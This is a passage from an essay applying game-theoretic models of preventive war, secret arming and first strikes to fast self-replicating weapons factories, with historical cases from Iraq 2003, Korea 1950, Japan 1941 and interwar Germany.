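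The declining side fights anyway because the rising side makes the offers and keeps the whole surplus. If the declining side made the offers, it would keep 0.6 a year after the shift instead of 0.2. Waiting would be worth 6.4, and it would fight only if its chance of winning was about to fall from 0.6 to below roughly 0.13. Powell's condition holds only when the shift is so large that no peaceful bargain can work, whoever makes the offers.

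Powell models a case in which the declining side makes the offers and war destroys a fixed share of the benefits. If the states are very patient, they fight when the drop in the declining side's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the benefits that survives, exceeds the share destroyed. If war destroys a fifth of the benefits, that chance has to fall by more than 25 percentage points for the states to fight. If war destroys half, no drop is large enough.

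A dominant power that expects to keep setting the terms can accept a large decline in its power, because its share of the surplus from avoiding war offsets some of the loss. If it expects its rival to set them, it may fight over a small decline. Who makes the offers can matter more than the size of the shift in power, but neither Fearon's model nor Powell's explains what determines this.

### Why speed matters

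In the first example, the declining side's chance of winning fell from 0.6 to 0.4 in one year, which led to war. If the same fall takes four years, at 5 percentage points a year, the rising side can prevent war by giving the declining side 0.85 of the benefit in the first year, 0.80 in the second, 0.75 in the third and 0.70 in the fourth. After that the declining side gets 0.2. At this pace, its chance of winning could fall by 40 points without a war, but a fall of 7 points in a single year would cause one.

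The rising side can give up this year's benefits, but its rival has little reason to trust promises about later years, when the rising side will be stronger and have less reason to keep them. If the rival declines slowly, the rising side has many years in which it still has a reason to make concessions, so it can offer more in total than it could during a rapid decline.

Bargaining more often would not help. If the sides made a new offer every day, with costs and patience unchanged, the rising side could hand over only one day's benefit at a time. That would compensate the declining side for a drop of less than 0.02 percentage points in its chance of winning. In the worked example of self-copying factories, a 4-to-1 lead disappears in two hours, and no payment out of current benefits could come close to compensating for that.

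In Powell's analysis, first-strike advantage is an extreme case of a shift in the balance of power. A state that negotiates instead of attacking gives its rival the chance to strike first, so the balance shifts against it at once. If a state has a 0.7 chance of winning when it strikes first and a 0.3 chance when its rival does, very patient states fight if war destroys less than about 29 per cent of the benefits.

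Fearon points out that the rising side may instead want to give away some of its new strength to avoid an attack. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make matching gains. A country with working assemblers could likewise hand some of them over. This would cancel a head start, but the gap would soon reopen if the country still had a shorter doubling time.

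### When nobody knows who will get the weapon first

Fearon and Powell assume that both sides can see the power shift coming. In *Arms Diffusion and War*, Bas and Coe (2012) treat the shift as uncertain. In their model, each state has some chance of acquiring a new weapon in every round of bargaining, and its rival knows the probability but not when it will happen.

A state that already has the weapon attacks only if losing its monopoly would hurt it more than a war would hurt both sides combined, and only if that loss is likely to come soon. Suppose the state has an 80 per cent chance of winning a war while it holds the monopoly and a 50 per cent chance once both sides have the weapon. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1 a round and d is again 0.9, the state attacks if its rival has more than a one in three chance of getting the weapon in each round.

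When a rival's chances of acquiring a weapon rise over time, the state with the monopoly has a reason to delay attacking until those chances are high, and it may wait too long. Bas and Coe think this helps explain why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, which came years earlier than American intelligence expected.

War can also break out before either side has the weapon. Bas and Coe found that the risk then depends on the expected shift, which is the average change in the balance of power across the possible outcomes of the next round. Suppose two equal rivals know that sole possession would raise a side's chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent, while shared possession would leave it at 50. If each has a 30 per cent chance of acquiring the weapon in the next round, each is as likely to get ahead as to fall behind, so the expected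 shift is zero and neither attacks. If one has a 60 per cent chance and the other 5 per cent, the slower side can expect its chance of winning to fall by 22 percentage points in the next round. With the same costs and patience as before, it attacks immediately.

The side that is slower to get a weapon may have another reason to attack. In Fearon's model, a declining state fears only a worse peace, because the balance always moves the same way. In Bas and Coe's model, it can also rationally fear a later war, because whoever gets the weapon first may fight to stop the other from getting it too. Their examples include the Musket Wars between Maori tribes in New Zealand. Their example of a war that began before either side had the weapon is the Six-Day War of 1967. It relies on a disputed account that Israel attacked partly because it feared an Egyptian strike on its nuclear programme.

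These dangers depend on both sides expecting the new technology to change the military balance. Most inventions barely change it, so governments that know nothing about the next one should expect almost no shift. Nobody has seen an assembler at work, which ought to make an early attack less likely, but a forecast can still create these dangers if governments believe it, even if it is wrong.

### Arms races between unequal builders

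In all these models, the military balance shifts for reasons outside the bargaining, whereas Gubrud's rivals change it themselves by building weapons. In *Arming and Arms Races*, a draft paper by Fearon (2011), two states decide in each period whether to build another unit of arms. Each then sees what the other built and decides whether to attack. An attacker wins if it has at least a fixed multiple of the defender's arms.

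Equal states build until neither could win by adding one more unit while the other added none. If an attacker needs 1.5 times as many units as the defender to win, the states stop at three each, because four against three isn't enough. If it needs only 1.1 times as many, they stop at eleven. The buildup brings stability because one more unit matters less as the arsenals grow. But if both states expect the buildup to cost too much, they may fight at the start instead.

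This route to stability fails if arsenals can double each generation. A side that builds for one generation while an equal rival stands still gets a 2 to 1 lead, however many weapons each side started with. If 2 to 1 is enough to win, no arsenal is large enough to be safe until the rivals reach their resource limits. If an attacker needs 4 to 1, the race can be stable, but only if each side notices the other's buildup and responds within two generations.

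Fearon only partly analyzed states that build at different speeds. The faster builder attacks immediately if its advantage is large enough. Otherwise both may build for a while without any risk of war. Later each side starts to make it uncertain whether it will build again, and from then on there is some chance that the faster side gets far enough ahead to attack. The model doesn't include any advantage from striking first, so it probably understates the danger in the kind of war that Gubrud described.

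In *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*, Jackson and Morelli (2007) model states that choose their arms afresh in each period. When the cost of war is moderate, there is always some chance of war, and it breaks out between states with different levels of arms. War becomes less frequent as extra arms do more to improve a state's chance of winning, because the states more often choose levels that offset each other. If war costs very little, even equally armed states attack to avoid the cost of arming in future.

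Powell describes the same motive and cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship. Factories that made weapons almost for free would weaken this motive for war but strengthen the others.

### Would a limited war settle anything?

Gartzke (1999) objected in *War Is in the Error Term* that commitment problems explain why states start fighting but not why they stop. Suppose a declining state attacks its rival and cripples the rival's prospects for growth. The attacker can now expect to be the stronger state in future and cannot credibly promise not to exploit that, so the war has reversed the commitment problem without removing it.

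Gartzke argued that if some settlement could end the war, well-informed governments would foresee it and agree to it before fighting. If they failed to agree because they were unsure of each other's strength, uncertainty caused the war and the power shift was incidental. If no settlement could end the war, the states would have to fight until one could not go on, and that prospect should frighten most governments into a bargain. Gartzke concluded that preventive wars between rational states must be intense and rare. He added that the rising side could in principle hand over the full value of the deal in advance. In the first example above, it would have to hand over an extra 1.2, which is more than everything in dispute is worth in a year.

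Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, agreed that the usual theory was incomplete. They counted 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended without total military victory. This is hard to explain if only the destruction of one side solves the problem. They modelled war as a series of battles, with a chance to negotiate before each one. In their model, a state that surprises its rival has a better chance of destroying it.

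In one model, rivals can't make peace at first because both are too eager to settle early. Neither can credibly threaten to fight long enough to make a surprise attack unprofitable. Each battle leaves less to gain from further fighting, and eventually the threats become credible and a settlement holds. By then, both sides may be worse off than if one had given up the whole prize at the start.

In Leventoğlu and Slantchev's model, destruction can make peace possible without eliminating either side. The power shift in the model comes from surprise attack, not from one side growing faster, but they expect their result to apply more widely because the underlying mechanism is the same. That seems plausible for ordinary industries, which take years to rebuild, but much less so for factories that could replace their losses within hours.

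A limited attack might still be worthwhile as a way to delay a rival. Bas and Coe left such attacks out of their model for simplicity, but noted that states would launch them for the same reasons as a full war if they were more efficient, and might have to repeat them. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the rival's industry doubles. Destroying all but one in a thousand of its factories sets it back by about ten doublings, which is ten years if its industry doubles every year but two and a half hours if it doubles every 15 minutes. Gartzke's objection is therefore strongest against the fastest technologies, where a limited strike gains almost no time and only conquest or permanent control would be enough.

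### Gubrud's two cases

The power-shift model is a good fit for an old superpower that attacks a fast-growing challenger. The superpower is the declining side, and the challenger cannot credibly promise to keep its demands modest once it is ahead. In the worked example, a superpower with 1,000 weapons discovers a rival with 64 and loses its lead in about 80 minutes, far too quickly for any series of payments to be made. The superpower will still attack only if the war is worth fighting. With d = 0.9 and a 60 per cent chance of winning, a declining side whose costs reach 0.5 a year will not attack, even if its chance of winning is about to fall to zero.

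A trailing side that arms in secret is harder to classify in the model. Although it is the weaker country in the long run, it is the declining side once its rival has discovered the buildup. It could demand concessions during its temporary lead, but the stronger country would take them back after overtaking it. This is a good explanation of why Gubrud's trailing side might feel compelled to use its lead before losing it.

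The power-shift model doesn't explain why the trailing side started the buildup. In Bas and Coe's model, a side that expects to lose the race for a new weapon either bargains or attacks at once; it cannot race ahead in secret. In Fearon's model of arming, each side sees what the other has built before deciding whether to attack. The reasons for building first and hiding it have to come from what the two governments don't know about each other.

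In both of Gubrud's unequal cases, the attacker need not fear that its rival will strike first. First-strike advantage better explains the standoff he described between equals. But it would make the unequal cases worse, because it narrows the range of deals both sides would accept while the military balance is shifting.

The trailing side also faces the harder war. A superpower that destroys a challenger's first few factories may be able to occupy the sites and watch for new ones. The trailing side has to defeat a country with faster factories or more resources, and a partial victory would leave that country able to rebuild and pull ahead again.

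## Why build in secret, and how does the rival respond?

Weapons that a rival doesn't know about cannot deter it or persuade it to make concessions. A trailing side gives up both benefits by hiding its buildup. It does so mainly because weapons take time to build, and a visible buildup would give the rival a reason to attack before the builder has anything to resist with. If the builder can keep the secret long enough, it can present its rival with a finished arsenal.

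The rival can foresee that a state may arm in secret, and may attack on suspicion alone. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) models this contest. In the model, the balance of power shifts only if a government decides to arm, rather than by itself as in Fearon's account of preventive war, and the rival may be unable to see whether the government has armed.

### A game of hidden arming

In the game, a target may arm, and a rival may attack to stop it. In each of two periods, the two players divide something worth 1.

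1. The target decides whether to invest in new weapons, at a cost k. The weapons will be ready only in the second period.
2. The rival looks for evidence. If the target has invested, the rival finds proof with probability s. If the target has not invested, the rival finds nothing.
3. The rival either attacks, which stops the weapons from arriving, or offers the target a share.
4. The target accepts the offer or fights.
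5. In the second period they bargain again. If the target has new weapons by then, it gets a larger share.

Let G be the present value of the extra share that the weapons would bring the target, k the cost of arming, and C the combined cost of a war. If G is less than k, arming isn't worth the cost. If G is less than C, the rival would rather live with an armed target than fight, so the target can build in the open. Secrecy matters only when G is greater than both k and C.

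If the rival finds proof that the target is investing, it attacks, and the target has spent k for nothing. If the rival could see every investment, the target would never arm and the rival would never have to attack. But if the rival attacked only when it had proof, a target that invested would get G with probability 1 - s, so arming in secret would be worthwhile whenever (1 - s)G is greater than k.

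If the target were certain to arm, the rival would attack even without proof, so the target would do better not to arm. But if the target were certain not to arm, a rival that found nothing would not attack, and the target would be tempted to arm. So the target arms some of the time, and a rival that has found nothing attacks some of the time, which leaves each side unsure what the other will do.

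Debs and Monteiro give formulas for how often each of these happens. The table applies them to a case where the weapons are worth 0.4 to the target, war costs 0.2 and arming costs 0.1. A mistaken war is an attack on a target that was not arming.

| Chance of finding proof | Target arms | Rival attacks after finding nothing | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
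| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
| 75% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% | no wars |

Better intelligence makes mistaken wars rarer, but below the 75 per cent threshold it barely reduces the chance of war. It even makes the target arm more often, because the rival becomes less willing to attack without proof. At the threshold, the danger of war suddenly disappears. The change would probably be more gradual between real governments, because they don't know exactly how good each other's intelligence is.

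When weapons are cheaper, the rival needs a better chance of finding proof to deter the target. If arming cost 0.01 instead of 0.1, as it might with factories that copy themselves, the rival would need a 97.5 per cent chance. With only a 50 per cent chance, it would attack 95 times in 100 after finding nothing, and a third of all wars would be mistaken. A faster buildup has a similar effect, because proof that arrives after the weapons are ready comes too late to stop them. If a buildup took a day, the rival might have to decide without any evidence.

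### Why effective attacks hit more innocent states

In a longer version of the game, a preventive war stops the target from arming for a set number of periods, and then the target gets another chance. In this example, each period is a year, and a benefit next year is worth 0.9 times the same benefit now. The new weapons have a one-time cost of 0.225 and raise the target's share by 0.1 in every later year. War costs 0.2, and the rival has an even chance of finding proof.

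If a war would delay the target by only one year, the rival doesn't think it's worth fighting, so the target arms and there is peace. If the delay would be three years, the target arms in 27 per cent of the years in which it could, and 65 per cent of the rival's wars are mistaken. With a delay of ten years, the target arms only 9 per cent of the time, and 87 per cent of the wars are mistaken.

A rival that can gain ten years by fighting will attack on slight suspicion, so a target that knows this will seldom arm. But when the rival finds nothing, it still attacks as often as before (half the time in this example), because the risk of such an attack discourages the target from arming. The chance of a mistaken attack per opportunity to arm therefore rises from 37 to 46 per cent, although the overall chance of war falls slightly.

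The rival could instead pay the target not to arm. In the example, an extra 2.4 per cent of what is in dispute every year would be enough. A war would also stop the target from arming, and the rival would pay nothing while the effect lasted. If the effect lasted more than twelve years, the rival would prefer war to the payments. The prospect of an effective attack thus makes a peaceful settlement harder to keep, even when the payments are small.

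### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro's example of a mistaken attack is the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq had repeatedly turned away weapons inspectors and made false statements about its chemical and biological weapons, but its pursuit of such weapons was limited. The Gulf War of 1990–91 had shown that Iraq's army was no match for American forces, so the United States could expect to win another war without heavy losses. A nuclear-armed Iraq would have been much harder to fight, and nobody could prove that Iraq had no hidden programme. On this reading, the American government's decision was mistaken but rational given what it knew.

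The game gives an innocent target no way to prove its innocence, whereas Iraq could have let inspectors in sooner. Schram (2020) suggests in *When Deterrence Fails* that one reason it did not is that inspectors would have recorded where Iraq kept its other arms, and its enemies could have used the information. Saddam Hussein may also have misjudged the likely punishment. In 1998, after Iraq turned inspectors away, the United States bombed its weapons facilities for four days and then stopped. Schram suggests that Saddam expected another limited strike. If the Americans had been worse at limited strikes, he might have feared an invasion more and been more open.

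Debs (2024), in *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, points out that Iraq also had little reason to trust an American promise to spare it if it complied. And Saddam wanted Iran and possible rebels at home to think he might still have such weapons. He was hiding weakness, but from the outside this looked much the same as hiding a buildup.

Lake (2010), in *Two Cheers for Bargaining Theory*, had already argued that private information was not an important obstacle to a deal and that leaders in both Washington and Baghdad deluded themselves. He added that bargaining theory leaves out the cost of governing a country after the war and the influence of domestic interest groups. A commentator in Washington Monthly doubted that the model explains the occupation, which was part of the plan from the start, and quoted Lake's reply to Debs and Monteiro that a rational model which predicts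 preventive war is not necessarily "the right model". In their rejoinder, *What Caused the Iraq War?*, Debs and Monteiro said that they and Lake agreed on many points and defended their account on the rest.

Lake's objection about beliefs is serious. In the model, the rival knows that it has no proof and attacks anyway, whereas many American officials were convinced that they had proof. The model can't represent that mistake because its signal never gives a false alarm. Adding false alarms would weaken its most hopeful result, since even an excellent intelligence service would then sometimes accuse an innocent state. The Iraq war is good evidence that a strong state will attack a weaker one over a buildup that isn't happening, but it does little to show that the state decides to attack in the way the model describes.

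### Keeping the rival guessing

States may have reason to hide their strength even if they do not fear a preventive attack. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, model two states that start with no secrets from each other. Each invests in its military, then they bargain, and if bargaining fails they fight with what they have built. In a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other guessing about its exact strength, although this creates a risk of war.

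For example, if a rival is certain that a state has built ten missiles, it will offer the state what ten missiles could win in a war. But the state could have built none, saved the money and accepted the same offer. If the rival is certain that the state has built none, it will offer so little that the state may do better to build ten and fight. So the rival cannot be certain of either arsenal, and the state's choice has to be unpredictable. The rival will then sometimes offer too little to a well-armed state.

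Meirowitz and Sartori think this helps explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power. Both the stronger side and the trailing side have the incentive. If both build in secret, a trailing side that believes it has taken the lead may not know about some of its rival's weapons.

### Hiding strength to keep surprise

A state that is ready to fight may still prefer to look weak. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2009) examines a puzzle in China's intervention in the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing through North Korea, and China wanted to stop them from unifying Korea. It issued warnings but hid the preparations that would have made them believable. Its troops marched over mountain roads, camouflaged themselves by day and stood still if aircraft appeared, and officers were allowed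 to shoot anyone who moved.

In late November the American command estimated that at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers" faced more than 440,000 UN troops. But China had moved over 300,000 soldiers into North Korea. On 24 November the UN forces began what they expected to be a final offensive, and a mass Chinese counterattack shattered it. The strategist Thomas Schelling, whom Slantchev quotes, wrote that the surprise had brought "stunning tactical advantages but no prospect of deterrence".

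Slantchev argues that a state may build in secret because a threat can fail, and the state must then fight a rival it has warned. If China had shown its army, American aircraft might have destroyed much of it before it reached the front, and the United States might have sent more troops. Hiding the army reduced China's chance of preventing the war but improved its chances in the fighting.

In his model, a state that may be strong or weak makes a demand. Its rival can accept or refuse, and if it refuses, it decides whether to mobilise further before the fight. "Strong" here means stronger than the rival might think, so a trailing side with a hidden arsenal would count as strong even if its rival were larger. Suppose a strong state wins 90 per cent of the time against an unprepared rival and 60 per cent against one that has mobilised, while a weak state wins 10 and 5 per cent of the time respectively.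 War reduces each side's payoff by 0.05, mobilising reduces the rival's by another 0.1, and the rival initially thinks the state is equally likely to be strong or weak.

In one equilibrium of the model, a strong state that reveals its strength can demand 0.75 of what is in dispute, and the rival refuses 85 per cent of the time and mobilises. If the state poses as weak, it can demand only 0.31, but the rival refuses half the time and fights unprepared. Both choices are worth 0.58 to the strong state on average, and it poses as weak one time in four. When it poses as weak, it prefers the rival to refuse, because war against an unprepared enemy is worth 0.85 to it.

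Slantchev finds that states feign weakness less often as catching the rival unprepared becomes more valuable, because the rival takes precautions on weaker suspicion. They feign it more often when mobilising is expensive for the rival. Factories that made arms almost for free would therefore make feigning weakness harder, even though they would make a secret buildup more tempting.

The model also gives states a reason not to treat a rival's silence as a sign of weakness. The deceiver can be misled too, because once it has made its rival overconfident, it can no longer learn anything from the risks the rival is willing to take. Slantchev admits that his account of Korea leaves out domestic politics in both countries, and that war may already have been unavoidable by November. China was also concealing an army it already had, so the case illustrates surprise but provides little evidence about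 secret production.

### Must a discovered builder strike?

In *Nanotechnology and International Security*, Gubrud suggested that a trailing side that secretly built up a lead might feel compelled to use it once its enemies found out. This cannot happen in Debs and Monteiro's game, because the rival finds proof before the weapons are ready and the builder has nothing to strike with. The builder usually does best to stop and let the rival see that it has stopped, since a rival that is sure of this can avoid a war. Gubrud's suggestion applies to a builder that already has a usable force when its rival finds out.

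Even then, the builder has a reason to attack soon only if its lead is shrinking. If both sides' factories double at the same speed, the builder may lose the advantage of surprise when the rival discovers the buildup, but it faces no time pressure to attack until one side runs short of resources.

The lead must also be large enough to disarm the rival. In the earlier example, the builder's factories double every 20 minutes and the rival's double every 15. If the builder needs a 4-to-1 lead and is discovered after half an hour, its gamble has already failed, and attacking would also lose it a war. If the secret lasts two hours, the builder has a huge lead but only 64 weapons. It does better to keep building, because its lead stays above 4 to 1 for four hours after the rival finds out and starts its own buildup. The builder faces a "use it or lose it" deadline, but it doesn't have to attack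 at once.

The builder may also be wrong about its lead. Six hours after it starts building, and four hours after it is discovered, it has about 262,000 weapons and can count about 65,000 on the other side. If the rival has hidden about 65,000 more, the real ratio is 2 to 1 instead of the apparent 4 to 1, and the attack fails.

Finally, the builder must be unable to use its lead to get a lasting settlement. If the window lasts only hours, concessions made during it are worth almost nothing, so the builder has to compare war now with the peace it expects after the rival has overtaken it. If p is its probability of winning and c is the harm it would suffer from war, it gains by striking when p - c is greater than the share it expects to keep in peace. With c at 0.2, a builder that expects to keep 0.3 needs a better than even chance of winning, while one that expects to lose everything will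 attack if its chance is just over one in five. A desperate government might therefore strike with a much smaller lead than a more secure one would need.

The stronger side can reduce this motive by offering a tolerable peace, if the builder believes the offer. Libya's experience gives builders a reason for doubt. Muammar Gaddafi gave up the country's nuclear weapons programme after the invasion of Iraq, and in 2011 rebels supported by NATO overthrew and killed him. But Debs found that doubtful promises do not by themselves cause war in his model, because the weaker side asks for more at the beginning. War comes when the stronger side hopes to defeat its opponent quickly and never have to make concessions again. If the weaker side survives the first battle, a stronger side that is reluctant to fight a long war makes a more generous offer. A builder that has been discovered might therefore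 gain more from dispersing its weapons so that they survive an attack than from attacking with them.

A trade would last longer if it changed what each side could do later. The builder could scrap weapons until the two forces were equal, while the stronger side handed over the design of its faster factories. Neither would then fall behind by waiting, as long as each could check the other's factories and the two had similar resources.

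A builder that expects a limited attack has less reason to strike first than one that expects an invasion. Schram describes how Israel discovered in 2007 that Syria was building a nuclear reactor, disabled Syrian air defences with a cyberattack and bombed the site. Syria lost the reactor but did not go to war over it. But a rival facing factories that could replace their losses in hours would probably choose a larger attack.

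The builder can also keep hiding the rest of the programme, because its rival may have found only part of it. It might admit to one small factory and hope that the rival prepares only for that, which would make the builder's lead last longer. But a rival that has found one factory may assume there are others and attack without waiting to find them.

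## When have weaker powers armed early or struck first?

In Gubrud's account, a trailing side arms early and in secret, its rival finds out, and the trailing side attacks before it loses the lead it gained by arming early. Japan in 1941, Germany between the world wars and the first Maori tribes to own muskets each did part of this. All three also had other motives, so it is hard to tell how much the fear of losing a lead mattered.

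### Japan in 1941

Japan was far weaker than the United States in shipbuilding and aircraft production. Its naval planners thought American yards could build well over three times as many ships as Japan's, and five or six times as many if the Americans converted merchant vessels and used mass production. At the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons of ships under construction or planned, compared with less than 320,000 tons for Japan. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a Japanese account written after the war, gives these figures.

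Japan had started building early. Under the naval treaties of the 1920s, it could have only six tons of battleships for every ten that the United States had. Its navy planned to make up the difference by ambushing the American fleet with submarines and light ships. According to *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*, Japanese officers gamed this plan extensively and never found the American fleet soon enough for it to work. The treaty ratio therefore looked dangerous. In 1936 Japan walked out of the naval talks and began to build quickly, and by 1940 its fleet was stronger than the American and British fleets in the Pacific combined, according to the US Army historian Louis Morton in *Japan's Decision for War*. Other governments could see that a big buildup was under way, but Japan hid its plan to attack Pearl Harbor and some details of the buildup, such as the size of its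 largest battleships.

Japan's advantage in the Pacific was not going to last, partly because of the war in Europe. In the summer of 1940, with Britain in danger of falling to Germany, the United States began a programme to enlarge its combat fleet by about 70 per cent. The US Navy's 1944 account, reprinted in GG Archives' *The Wartime Navy*, gives the possible loss of British sea power as a reason.

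The Japanese navy estimated that at the outbreak of war it had 70 to 75 per cent of the strength of the whole American navy. Even on the most optimistic view, it expected that ratio to fall to about 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent or less in 1944. If ships were equally good and Lanchester's square law held, Japan's fighting strength would fall from roughly half the American level to a quarter, and then to less than a tenth. The forecast for aircraft was worse. Japanese planners expected their navy to get 4,000 new planes in 1942, when they thought American factories would build 47,900.

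Japan's dwindling oil supply gave it a second deadline. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japanese assets in the United States. Britain and the Dutch supported the freeze, and Japan could no longer buy the oil it needed. The head of Japan's Planning Board predicted collapse within two years. Admiral Osami Nagano, the navy's chief of staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war, and he doubted that it could win a sweeping victory in that time. At the time, he advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and coming to terms with the United States.

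By November Nagano was arguing that if war came, it should come soon. On the 4th he told a military council that Japan had a good chance in the opening battles if they began in early December, but that he could not predict the outcome after several years. On the 5th the army's chief of staff, Gen Sugiyama, said that every day of delay would put Japan at a greater disadvantage. His first reason was that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. He also pointed to the growing defences of the Philippines, closer cooperation among Japan's enemies and the danger that Japan would also have to fight in Siberia by the spring. The weather favoured December too. The government made its final decision for war on 1 December, and Japan attacked a week later.

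The shrinking ratio explains when Japan attacked better than why it chose to fight. Japan's leaders had known about the American programme since 1940, and their forces had begun preparing for a wider war late that year, but only the loss of oil led them to review intensively whether Japan could fight one. They also had an alternative to war. In October the prime minister, Fumimaro Konoye, wanted to give way temporarily on withdrawing troops from China, the issue that had stalled talks with Washington. The war minister, Hideki Tojo, refused, and Konoye resigned. Japan's leaders also wanted Southeast Asia's oil, rubber and bauxite for their own sake.

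Japan in 1941 is one of the clearest examples of a desperate government attacking despite poor odds. Morton concludes that its leaders saw a choice between war and submission, and would probably have chosen war even if they had fully understood the risks. A prince of the imperial family wrote that Japan was "doomed to collapse even without war".

Historians disagree about how foolish the decision was. The naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison called the Pearl Harbor attack strategically idiotic, while Morton thinks the plan was not entirely unrealistic. Japan hoped to cripple the American fleet, use the next 18 months to two years to fortify its conquests, and then offer a settlement that Washington would prefer to a long war. It did not expect to conquer the United States. It was trying to turn a temporary lead into a permanent gain by seizing territory that would still be hard to attack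 after the lead had gone.

Japan's plan depended on the Americans agreeing to fight a limited war. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who devised the Pearl Harbor attack, had warned that victory would mean marching into Washington. Morton suggests that Japan's main mistake was attacking the United States at all, since it might have stayed out if Japan had attacked only British and Dutch territory. In a February 1941 poll, only 39 per cent of Americans supported risking war to keep Japan out of Singapore and the Dutch East Indies. Japanese leaders had discussed at length whether to leave the United States alone, but were convinced that the Americans would fight anyway.

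### Germany from 1919 to 1935

Germany was militarily weak after the First World War because of the Treaty of Versailles, not a shortage of resources. The treaty limited its army to 100,000 men and banned military aircraft, tanks and submarines. But Germany still had a great deal of industry, including the largest chemical industry in Europe, and could have built far larger forces than the treaty allowed.

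The German army therefore did much of its forbidden work abroad. *Sowing the Wind*, an article by the historian Ian Johnson in War on the Rocks, describes its joint bases with the Soviet army. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at an airfield at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow, and all seven German aircraft makers sent prototypes there for testing. Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested tanks at Kazan, and German and Soviet scientists experimented with poison gas at two other sites.

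The CIA's *The Lohmann Affair* describes the navy's own secret fund. Captain Walther Lohmann controlled at least $25 million, most of it from selling warships that the Allies had ordered Germany to scrap. He subsidised a submarine design office in the Netherlands, arranged for a submarine to be built in Spain and paid for "commercial" aircraft that closely resembled foreign fighters and bombers. He also started a bacon company, partly because he thought its refrigerator ships could carry troops in wartime, but it went bankrupt. In August 1927 a newspaper exposed his subsidies to a film company, but the cabinet kept the treaty violations out of the scandal. Spending on illegal projects then rose from $1.7 million in 1928 to $5.25 million in 1933.

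Britain and France knew about much of this. The Manchester Guardian reported the dealings with the Soviet Union in December 1926. A month later the Allied inspectors wrote in their final report that Germany "had never had the intention of disarming". *Disarmament in Perspective* (Burns and Urquidi, 1968) summarises two later British assessments. In January 1930 General Milne, the head of the British army, listed eight kinds of violation, including a revived general staff and the training of about 7,000 men beyond the legal limit. Colonel Marshall-Cornwall, the military attaché in Berlin, reported on an anti-tank gun that was officially a dummy. The barrel was wooden, but the shield, sights and most of the carriage were steel, and he thought the army could fit real barrels within hours.

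Neither officer considered Germany an immediate threat, and they were right. In 1931 the German army had ten working tanks and 70 military aircraft. In March 1933 it had enough ammunition for two weeks of war with Poland. Milne was also right that the Germans were laying the foundations for a large expansion later.

Historians still disagree about whether the treaty worked. Burns and Urquidi conclude that the Allies achieved their basic aim of disarming Germany, and that their inspectors missed no important violation before they left in 1927. Johnson argues in War on the Rocks that the treaty failed to hold back German military technology, and that Western leaders vastly underestimated it in the later 1930s. The two views are compatible because Germany had hidden few weapons but many tested designs and trained people. Counting its tanks in 1931 would therefore have given little idea of how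 many it could build by 1939. Gubrud had much the same worry about "virtual" arsenals.

France sometimes used force. French troops occupied several German cities in April 1920, after German forces entered a neutral zone to put down an insurrection. In January 1923 French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, over unpaid reparations. Germany responded by refusing to admit French and Belgian inspectors, and inspections stopped for almost two years. Britain took no part in the Ruhr occupation. It regarded most of the remaining violations as minor and was impatient to end inspections. France, in Johnson's view, lacked the power to act alone, and British and American companies were eager to do business with Germany.

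The Allies thus had plenty of proof, but in Debs and Monteiro's game proof is enough for an attack only if the new weapons matter more than the damage a war would do. Each violation looked small and the last war had been ruinous, so Britain in particular had little reason to fight.

Hitler nevertheless expected an attack. In December 1932 he wrote that the greatest danger was the impression that German rearmament was speeding up, and that France would never have a better reason for a preventive war (*Hitler's Letter to Colonel Walther von Reichenau on Germany's Situation*). On 3 February 1933, a few days after he became chancellor, he told his military commanders that the army's buildup would be the most dangerous time. He said that if France had real statesmen, it would attack before Germany was ready (*Hitler's Comments at a Dinner with the Chiefs of the Army*, from notes by a general who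 was present).

Germany then gave up secrecy within about two years. The bases in the Soviet Union closed in 1933. On 9 March 1935 Hitler announced that Germany would no longer observe the treaty's limits on air power, and a week later he announced conscription and an army more than three times the permitted size. No country attacked Germany in response. In June, long before the buildup was complete, its announcement won Germany a concession from Britain, a naval agreement that in effect cancelled the treaty's limits on the German navy.

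Scholars give several explanations for why Britain and France still held back. Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders understood the Nazi threat and were buying time. By 1936, when German troops marched into the demilitarised Rhineland, they believed that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour and that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade. Other historians put more weight on memories of the last war, guilt over Versailles and a failure to grasp what Hitler wanted. Fuerst (2010), in *On the Strategic Implications of Power Shifts*, argues that Germany saw France's reluctance to act and exploited it, first in the Rhineland and then in Czechoslovakia.

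Before 1935 Germany had no lead to lose. Its generals wanted to escape from weakness and recover territory from Poland. Germany did gain a temporary advantage later, if the British forecast was right, and Hitler seems to have thought so too. In November 1937 he told his commanders that Germany's relative strength would decline after 1943–45. Historians dispute how much this belief influenced his decision to go to war in 1939. It can't have been his original motive, because he was already talking about conquering land in the east in 1933, when Germany was still almost defenceless.

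### The Musket Wars

The Maori tribes that began the Musket Wars were better armed than their rivals. They lived on the northern coast of New Zealand, where European traders and whalers mostly stopped in the early nineteenth century, so they got muskets first. Their lead came from location rather than wealth or industry, and they had no arms production to hide.

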